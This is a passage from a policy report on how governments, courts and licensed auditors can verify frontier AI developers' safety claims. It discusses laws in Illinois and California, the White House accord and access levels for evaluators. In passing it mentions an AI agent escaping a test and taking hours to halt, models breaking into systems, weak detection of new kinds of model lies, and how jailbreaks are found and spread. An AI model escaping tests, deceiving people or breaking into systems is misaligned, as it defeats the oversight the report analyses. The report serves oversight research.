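The British and American testing bodies depend on developers' cooperation. Britain's AISI is part of a government department but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, no law obliges companies to give it their models. What AISI may publish about an unreleased model presumably also depends on its agreement with the company. Some of its findings reach the public through the developer's own system card, as with GPT-6 Astra.

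The European Commission had the same problem before August. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says that companies in the US grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the institute that houses CAISI.

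The White House has asked for more cooperation but has not required it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the federal AI security center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could keep a future president from closing the center, but the center would still have no right to see a model unless Congress added one.

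The public has lately learned very little from the center. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found that many details of the government's new review process were confidential. If a company and a testing center agree to keep a result secret, readers of the company's system card learn nothing from the test.

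### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

State governments in the US can also force disclosure through the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

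SB 53's narrow ban on false statements would not cover most of these claims, but state consumer protection laws generally prohibit deceptive claims about any product.

If the cases go ahead, the states can demand OpenAI's internal documents and question its employees under oath. They could ask, for example, whether staff knew, when the company advertised its alerts to parents, how often those alerts failed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers had no way to find that out. In the 1990s, lawsuits by state attorneys general against cigarette makers made millions of pages of internal documents public.

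A lawsuit is still a poor substitute for regular inspection. It usually begins after someone has been hurt and can take years. A judge may keep sensitive documents sealed, and a company can settle before a trial makes them public.

The threat of a suit may still affect what companies claim. After the November elections, law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these matched what they told Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. It also advised them to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice will probably make more accurate safety claims, but they may also make fewer.

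### Can governments find the people?

A legal right to inspect AI models is little use to a government without staff who can do it. Pisonero Hernández reports that the EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But the office also has to enforce rules on copyright and labeling AI-generated content. In July Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, with the aim of having it running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Commission gained the right to test models before it had all the capacity it wanted.

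The US center is in a worse position. Its $10 million annual budget would pay the API bills for about 25 investigations like the one METR did of OpenAI's agents, with nothing left for salaries.

Governments also have trouble competing for staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher than at universities. But AISI has recruited staff despite its lower pay. Its budget is about eight times that of the US center, and it offers work that few employers can, such as testing several rival companies' models before release.

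Other regulators have found ways around the pay gap. Congress exempted US bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission from the normal federal pay scale so that they could compete for financial experts. The Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees that help pay for its reviewers, and it consults committees of outside scientists. Nguyen and colleagues suggest copying an intelligence-agency scheme that pays for students' education in return for several years of service.

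Regulators can also leave much of the work to companies and check the results. Drug makers run their own clinical trials under the FDA's rules. The US aviation regulator goes further and lets aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes in which public bodies, or private firms they appoint, tended to do more of the testing where risks were high and information was sensitive. They also cite its finding that too much public involvement could make reviews less efficient.

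The EU already draws on outside experts. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Most of the panel's members are academics, according to the European Commission. When the Commission appoints experts to test a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it could count against groups like METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience because they have worked with developers.

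It is hard to make government inspections faster just by spending more on them. By early December, nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, and OpenAI had released two new generations of models in the meantime. The Commission had no enforcement powers until August, which explains part of the delay, and it could have used interim measures if it had thought the danger urgent. Even so, a slow investigation, like a slow audit, will usually be about a model the company has already replaced. It can still establish whether the company told the truth about its procedures, which change more slowly than its models do.

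### Political pressure and capture

A government inspector's boss may want a particular answer. In April 2026 the US center's director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, reports that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

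Nobody has produced evidence of interference, and some people think a closer connection to the president could bring the center more influence and money. But outsiders would struggle to detect interference now that the center has stopped publishing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at a White House event in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration has also given the center a new name that does not suggest skeptical inspection, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

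Industry can influence a regulator without a politician's help. The regulator needs companies' cooperation, hires from them and may lose its staff to them. Hatheway notes that the US center describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. OpenAI has lobbied for the center to get more money and support. It may sincerely want stronger oversight, or it may want a friendly federal reviewer to replace stricter ones in the states.

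President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web. The planned investigations concern two more American companies, so European officials will have to weigh the risk of a trade dispute, even if they would like to decide only on the evidence.

Supporters of government inspection reply that every reviewer faces pressure, and that a law can at least limit it. A legislature could give the agency's director a fixed term, require the agency to publish its findings, and restrict officials from moving straight to the companies they reviewed. These rules would not guarantee honest reviews, but they would make interference easier to notice, because a president who removed the director early or blocked a report would have to do so openly.

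### Too much power in one place

A government strong enough to check AI developers could also misuse its access. Officials who decide whether a model may go on sale could delay one from a company whose executives had criticized the president, or favor a domestic company over a foreign one. An agency that finds out how well an unreleased model breaks into computers might want to use the model, which would give it a reason to keep the results secret. This concern is stronger when intelligence agencies run the reviews. Hatheway reports that in May the White House was considering putting the National Security Agency and other security officials in charge of reviewing new models.

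In the EU, one institution, the Commission, investigates a company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine. The Commission must give reasons when it requests access, and the company can see most of the evidence and challenge the fine in court. These checks mainly protect the company. They would protect the public less if the Commission were too lenient, because the company would have no reason to appeal.

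Nguyen and colleagues discuss a proposed industry-funded standards body, but much of their advice would also suit a public regulator. They would have different institutions write the safety standards, build shared testing tools and evaluate the models, with separate funding for each job. A small group with security clearance could use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the most dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues want these three categories settled before the first secret finding, because they expect officials to classify more and more if nobody sets a limit.

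Involving several governments also reduces the danger. The White House could silence the US center, but it could not stop the European Commission from asking questions or a state attorney general from suing. But developers would face reviews with different deadlines and standards, and might have to give several governments access to the same model. Each additional copy of the weights would give thieves another target. The July regulation therefore requires the Commission to assess outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

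## The case for private auditors under public rules

Most governments have too few specialists to inspect every frontier developer, and private auditors have no power of their own to make a developer cooperate. Some people therefore want private organizations to check the developers while a government decides which organizations qualify, sets the standard they apply, and punishes failure. Brundage and colleagues favor a version of this. In 2026 three American states passed laws that partly adopt this approach.

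### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes one of the most ambitious versions of this approach. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* calls Hadfield "a key architect of regulatory markets". In these markets, a government sets the required result but leaves the method open. It licenses private regulators and requires each company in the industry to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete for customers, and the government revokes the license of any that fail to achieve the result.

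Suppose a government required developers to stop an AI agent within ten minutes of the first alarm that it had escaped from a test. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to do this. One private regulator might order surprise drills, and another might install software that records every alarm and halt. If developers learned to prepare for the drills, the government could renew only the second regulator's license. The legislature would not have to guess the better method in advance, or rewrite the law if a new kind of model made that method ineffective.

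Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a similar system, calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set outcome-based safety standards and that licensed IVOs compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. But Fathom would let developers choose whether to take part. Those that did would gain a signal that customers trust and "legal clarity", presumably about what they could be held liable for. A voluntary system is easier to get through a legislature, but the developer that most needs checking could opt out.

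Supporters of both versions argue that elected officials should decide how much risk the public bears, because that is a political question. They would leave the technical question of whether a particular model exceeds that risk to private auditors, because most of the people who can answer it work outside government. A licensed auditor also has more to lose than one client. If it has four frontier developers as customers and ignores a problem at one of them, it could lose its license and, with it, all four customers.

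The government would still need some experts, because it could not tell a good IVO from a bad one without understanding their tests. But it would need fewer to supervise a handful of IVOs than to inspect every developer itself.

A harder problem is that outcome standards work best when the outcomes can be counted. A government can count car crashes and tighten its standards if there are too many. It can't do this for AI catastrophes, because it hopes none will ever happen. It would have to use indirect measures, such as the time taken to halt an agent or the share of jailbreaks that succeed, and a developer could do well on these while an unmeasured danger grew.

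### Who has adopted what

Illinois has the only American law that requires frontier developers to have an audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of it follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later.

California focused on the auditors instead. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes two measures, signed in September, that are meant to work together. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's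 HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, so legislators there may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

At the federal level, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on September 29. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

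| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | It has promised to, but has no legal duty |
| Who may audit? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Anyone on the state registry | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Against what standard? | One section of the act, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework | Working groups will write standards | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
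| With what access? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Depends on the coming standards | The accord does not specify |
| Who sees the report? | The public gets a summary and a redacted copy | Depends on the coming standards | A committee of the company's board |
| What happens on failure? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Unregistered auditors may not work | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

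Members of Congress have their own proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, but neither had become law by early December. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House AI task force report had been "rendered obsolete" by progress in the technology.

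Anthropic has argued for licensing evaluators, but not consistently. Fathom reports that the company's Advanced AI Framework called for qualified independent evaluators, supported by standards, licensing and pooled funding, because "self-assessment is not enough". But the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would not have required evaluators to have a license. The Next Web reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticized the bill as weaker than the main one already before Congress, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

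### Who counts as an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets two main tests for an auditor. The first is "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models. The second is independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

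The developer decides who is competent to do the audit, and nobody else has to approve the auditor before it starts work. The attorney general could challenge the choice only afterward, by arguing in court that the developer had not had a proper audit. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers can at least look for signs of a bad choice.

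California has roughly the reverse arrangement, with a registry of auditors but no duty to hire one. The two states' laws may complement each other. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so auditors who examine them there for the Illinois audit will presumably need to be on California's registry. Illinois also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any such standards exist yet for frontier AI. If California's working groups produce good ones, auditors could use them to meet the Illinois requirement.

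Working groups may also produce weak standards. Stakeholders in AI auditing include the developers, who would prefer a cheap audit, and the auditors, who could profit from a complicated one. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, because its value depends on what the state asks of applicants and whether it removes auditors who do careless work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Supporters of public rules can cite this as a reason to act, since other occupations became professions through a register and a common standard.

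### Did the company follow its framework, and is the framework any good?

An auditor can check whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework by using the framework itself as the standard. To check whether those promises were enough to keep people safe, the auditor needs a standard from outside the company.

Suppose a framework promises that testers will make 100 attempts to jailbreak each model, and that the company will release the model only if all fail. The auditor finds records of 100 failed attempts, so the company complied. But 100 failures in a row rule out only a success rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If criminals made 10,000 attempts of the same kind, as many as 300 might succeed. To judge the framework's adequacy, the auditor would have to ask whether 100 attempts were enough, whether the testers were skilled, and whether anyone should accept a 3% success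 rate in a model that could help make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the June 27 alert shows the same difference. If OpenAI had promised in its framework only that staff would review every alert, an auditor would have had to report that the company complied. The more useful finding would have been that on-call staff should not be able to let such a test continue without someone else's approval.

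Illinois mostly requires the first kind of check. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. Like the California and New York laws, that section requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but sets no minimum for what they must promise in it. A company could set a very high danger threshold, describe it clearly, and pass the audit.

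The act leaves the auditor some room to go further. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how the company appoints and "empowers" the senior people responsible for them. An auditor could write in that assessment that the head of safety had no power to delay a release, even if the developer never promised that power in its framework.

Section 10 also contains the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If auditors must assess compliance with the whole section, as a literal reading suggests, they have to consider whether the developer's published claims about such risks are true. They might then have to examine the records behind OpenAI's claim that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, if that counts as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster describes the audit more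 narrowly, as covering the act's "framework requirements", and developers will probably prefer that reading. Under it, an auditor could confirm that a company followed every procedure in its framework without checking whether its system card was accurate.

Incident reports fall outside the audit on either reading, because Section 15 contains the duty to report them. The auditor can still check whether the company followed its framework's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. Oddly, Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal regime instead only if that regime requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, which is stricter than what its own law requires.

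Lawmakers had a reason to begin with compliance, since there is no agreed standard for adequacy. If they told auditors to judge adequacy anyway, private firms paid by the companies they audit would be deciding how much danger the public should accept.

Compliance checks are also useful on their own. They can expose a company that skips its tests when a launch is late, and they make it harder for companies to ignore the promises they publish.

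But a compliance audit, like a fine for breaking a framework, rewards vague promises. A company can fail an audit if it promises to halt escaped agents within ten minutes, but almost can't if it promises only to "respond appropriately." Supporters reply that a company must publish and justify any weakening of its framework, so customers and critics can object. That would help if a company weakened a good framework, but less if the framework was vague from the beginning.

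The better reply is that compliance audits can come first and standards later. One reason to add standards is that, as the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) observes, assessments against a defined standard can be highly effective in prompting specific action, such as required repairs or a decision about whether a product may be sold. A state agency in Illinois must report on the law every year from 2029 and may recommend changes, which could include minimum standards. Hadfield and Fathom would have the government set the required outcome from the start, but none of the three states has done so yet.

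### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

The Illinois auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act doesn't mention testing the model, examining its weights or interviewing staff, although an auditor could argue that judging the company's controls requires all three. If the developer disagreed, the auditor could refuse to sign but could not sue the company under the act.

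The developer may also ban the auditor from copying documents, restrict note taking, and require the auditor to read everything on the company's premises. These rules protect secrets that a thief or rival would want, but they make it harder for the auditor to get a second opinion or to show, a year later, why it reached its conclusion.

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy along with a brief summary. As in California, the developer chooses what to redact, so readers can't be sure whether a passage about poor security was removed because publishing it would be dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

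It's not clear that the state can see more of the report than the public can. The act requires developers to show the report to the attorney general on request "with redactions", but a later section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to have some. If the attorney general has to go to court to get an unredacted copy, the state will often be relying on the same document as everyone else.

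Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public would not see these summaries, but a state official could compare them with the next audit report and ask about anything that didn't match.

### What a bad report costs

A company that fails to have the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an AAL-2 audit could cost more than the first fine, so a developer might save money by skipping it. The fine itself therefore adds very little pressure, but the developer would probably still have the audit, because the lawsuit would be public and its customers would ask what it was hiding.

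If the auditor finds that the company broke its own framework, there is no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue and use the report as evidence. Illinois law doesn't let the state block a model's sale because of an auditor's findings, and it has no specific penalty for an auditor who misses an obvious problem or deliberately ignores one.

The case for public rules is strongest on that last gap. The Transparency Coalition says one reason to trust auditors is that fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear for its reputation hadn't stopped Andersen from approving them. In 2002 Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit companies on the US stock market, and can fine those firms or bar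 them from auditing those companies.

A public overseer of AI auditors could do the same. It might choose one finished audit in ten, repeat some of the tests, and ask to see the evidence behind each conclusion. Auditors would not know in advance which audits the overseer would choose. This would take much less labor than inspecting every developer, but it would require auditors to keep good records. An Illinois developer can forbid its auditor to copy or retain those records, so a legislature creating such an overseer would have to give it access to them on the developer's premises.

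### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House accord is weaker than the Illinois law in most respects, but its auditors should start about a year earlier. Under the accord, companies should have four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

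The September text gave no dates, but on December 3 the White House announced a timetable it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

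The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they finish writing the standards the auditors are meant to use. This could help if the auditors criticized the drafts, but under the accord they check only whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. For example, an alarm that the company designed to ring after an hour would pass if it did so.

The accord describes the auditors as "independent" but doesn't otherwise define who qualifies. Unlike Illinois, it doesn't rule out an auditor in which the company owns shares. A specialist who tested one model for three weeks might also satisfy it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline. A company could sign a contract on December 31,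 receive a report a year later, and show it only to its board.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is fair.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also doubted that outsiders could do the work, because it is "very hard" for them to get into such complex models. His doubt is odd because the agreement relies on outside auditors, but it is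 a reasonable worry about hiring them in a hurry.

The accord's one advantage over the Illinois audit is that it clearly covers break-ins like those of 2026. Its first layer says companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so an auditor working under the accord should look at how well a company prevents such break-ins. The Illinois audit concerns frameworks for catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that break-ins this small are outside it.

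The board committee could also be useful. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. An outside auditor who reported to independent directors could have raised those concerns with them without going through the executives. The directors might also have ignored the concerns, but they could not later have claimed to be unaware of them.

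Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and according to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Illinois expects a federal substitute to include audits of incident reporting, which the accord lacks. If Congress enacted only the accord's measures, Illinois could therefore keep its own audits unless the new law overrode them.

### A single body for the whole industry

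Competition among auditors can make tests better or just easier to pass. If developers can choose among five licensed IVOs, the least demanding one may win the most business. Anthropic's framework acknowledged this danger by proposing safeguards against developers shopping for an evaluator. The government can revoke licenses, but it first has to notice that standards are slipping at all five.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules,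 and hears appeals against its penalties.

A single AI body modeled on FINRA would have two advantages over competing independent verification organizations. Developers could not choose a more lenient inspector, and the body could act on its own findings without waiting for an attorney general to sue. It could also pay its staff more than the government does, because it would be funded by its members, as FINRA is, and not by taxes.

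The comparison with FINRA is weaker in other ways. FINRA supervises thousands of firms, so losing one hardly affects its budget. An AI body might have fewer than ten important members, and two or three of them could supply much of the income and expertise it needed. If those members wanted a rule relaxed, its staff would find it hard to refuse. FINRA's rules also build on decades of securities law and cover wrongs that are fairly easy to define, such as trading with a customer's money without permission. An AI body would have to write its rules while researchers still disagreed about how to measure the dangers.

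A single body would also repeat its mistakes across every model it reviewed. If its standard test for biological weapons missed an important skill, none of its reviews would catch it, whereas one of several competing IVOs might test for it. The government could get some of that variety by having the body hire different outside teams for each inspection, but then it would again have to decide which teams were good enough.

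### Could audits protect the companies instead?

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment is very easy to design badly, even though it sounds like common sense. A poor system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A frontier AI law could easily have the same flaw. An auditor might spend months reviewing a company's framework for managing biological weapons risks and publish an entirely favorable report, while the company's chatbot gave dangerous advice to teenagers.

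Supporters of the state laws can reply that the first audits have to be narrow because so few auditors are qualified, and that audits should start with the worst dangers. Consumer protection laws still apply to the chatbot, and public testers can check it without an auditor's access. This reply is persuasive as long as the developer doesn't let parents think the auditor examined the product their children use.

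The worry that audits will shield companies matters most for Fathom's version, which attracts developers by offering them legal clarity. If a certificate made it harder to sue a developer, people hurt by its model could lose their case because an IVO had made a mistake. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks AI's risks will fall only with "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race among developers. He was criticizing the White House accord, but his argument applies to any scheme that gives certified developers protection from lawsuits.

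A legislature could limit the legal protection it offers developers who volunteer for audits. It could let a developer cite its certificate as evidence that it had been careful, while leaving the jury free to disagree. It could also bar a company from citing the certificate if it had withheld information from its auditor or changed the model since the audit. But the weaker the protection, the less reason a developer has to volunteer. If the audit is compulsory, as it is in Illinois, the state doesn't have to offer the company anything in return.

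AB 1405, which sets up California's registry of AI auditors, is meant to keep unqualified people from selling worthless audits, but it covers conducting an audit as well as offering one. If officials interpreted "AI audit" broadly, a developer might complain that a university lab or a children's charity had audited its chatbot without registering. Most public testing so far has been evaluation rather than audit, and California could remove the doubt by stating that such testing needs no registration.

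Developers object that 50 states could demand 50 different audits. So far that has not happened. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical apart from the audit, and reports that OpenAI endorses them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Only one of the three laws requires an audit, and the developer must post the redacted report on its website, so readers in the other 49 states can use it too.

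## What access each kind of claim requires

The materials a reviewer should ask for depend on the claim. Checking whether a safety committee met before a release requires records such as the committee's minutes, while checking whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon requires access to the model itself. An Illinois auditor will be entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the European Commission can ask for nearly everything a developer's employees can see, but neither rule specifies which materials a reviewer should request for a given claim.

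*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at an AI research conference, sorts safety claims by the material an outsider needs to evaluate them. It reports that failures to reproduce results are concentrated among the claims with the most serious consequences.

### Capability

To confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a reviewer has to try hard to bring it out. Refusals can hide an ability, so reviewers want a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that comparing this version with the finished product also shows how much the safeguards contribute.

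Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three Access Levels to fill the gap. These describe what a developer gives the testers and are separate from AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence the finished audit justifies.

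| Access Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, including versions without safeguards and versions from earlier in training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions, how well the filters perform, and whether internal tests gave conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
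| AL2 (gray-box) | Also train it further on their own data, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read its internal calculations and examine the filters directly | Also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

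Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that the code allows other interpretations. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They thought developers could already offer AL2. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

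Even AL1 gives far more access than a customer gets, although both count as black-box access. It also gives more than some official testers have had. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious problems. They have no time to build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that broke, and would barely get through any extra documents from the developer.

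A reviewer also needs to run enough sessions at once to finish the tests in time. Suppose a reviewer has 50 tasks that each take an AI agent eight hours, and runs each one ten times to average out random variation. The tests take 4,000 hours of agent time. If the developer allows 20 sessions at once, they take more than eight days, which is too long for a reviewer who has a week. With 200 sessions they take about a day, so the reviewer has time to fix a faulty tool and start again.

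Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how much of a model it could see, and how many queries it could make. When the task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditing network helped most, because the difference can be measured from the classifier's outputs.

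Detecting lies by four open-weight language models depended more on access to the models' internals than on the number of conversations available. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Detectors with 3,000 conversations and no internal access averaged 0.90. Those with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer averaged 0.92, and those with 3,000 conversations and one layer reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

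A developer could therefore compromise by showing reviewers one layer and allowing many queries. But even detectors with the most data and full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds. Passing such a detector would be weak evidence that a model wasn't deceiving people in unanticipated ways.

Outside evaluators and government institutes already get some helpful-only models by agreement, and the European Commission can demand access to a model on the market. The public has access only to the finished product, unless the developer releases the weights.

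### Safeguard strength

If a developer claims that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past its safeguards, a reviewer can work out how many failed attacks would support that figure. Let *p* be the share of attacks that succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The reviewer then looks for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

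(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is under 1%. To support a claim of "under 0.1%", the reviewer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success, or about 4,700 with one success. Four successes in 5,000 attempts, a rate of 0.08%, would not support the claim, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.18%.

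This calculation assumes that test attacks resemble a random sample of the attacks the model will face in use. But real attackers give up on what fails, improve what nearly works, and share what succeeds. One person might need 5,000 attempts to find a jailbreak, a success rate of 0.02%. If thousands of people then copied it, most of their attempts might succeed, even though the model hadn't changed.

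The test attempts may not be independent either. If testers write 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 basic tricks, then when one wording fails, similar wordings are likely to fail too. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent attempts, and the reviewer can say only that the success rate is under about 10%.

A developer could make a more useful claim about effort, for example that five specialists who knew how the filters worked spent 400 hours without finding a jailbreak. A reviewer could check the hours and the specialists' experience, then hire different people to look for one. They would work faster if they could see which filter had blocked each attempt and how close it came to getting through. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes this kind of information, including filter scores and known weaknesses.

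The public can attack the released product, though terms of service often forbid it. One jailbreak that anyone can repeat disproves a claim that the product can't be jailbroken. An amateur's failed attempt adds very little support for that claim.

### Identity

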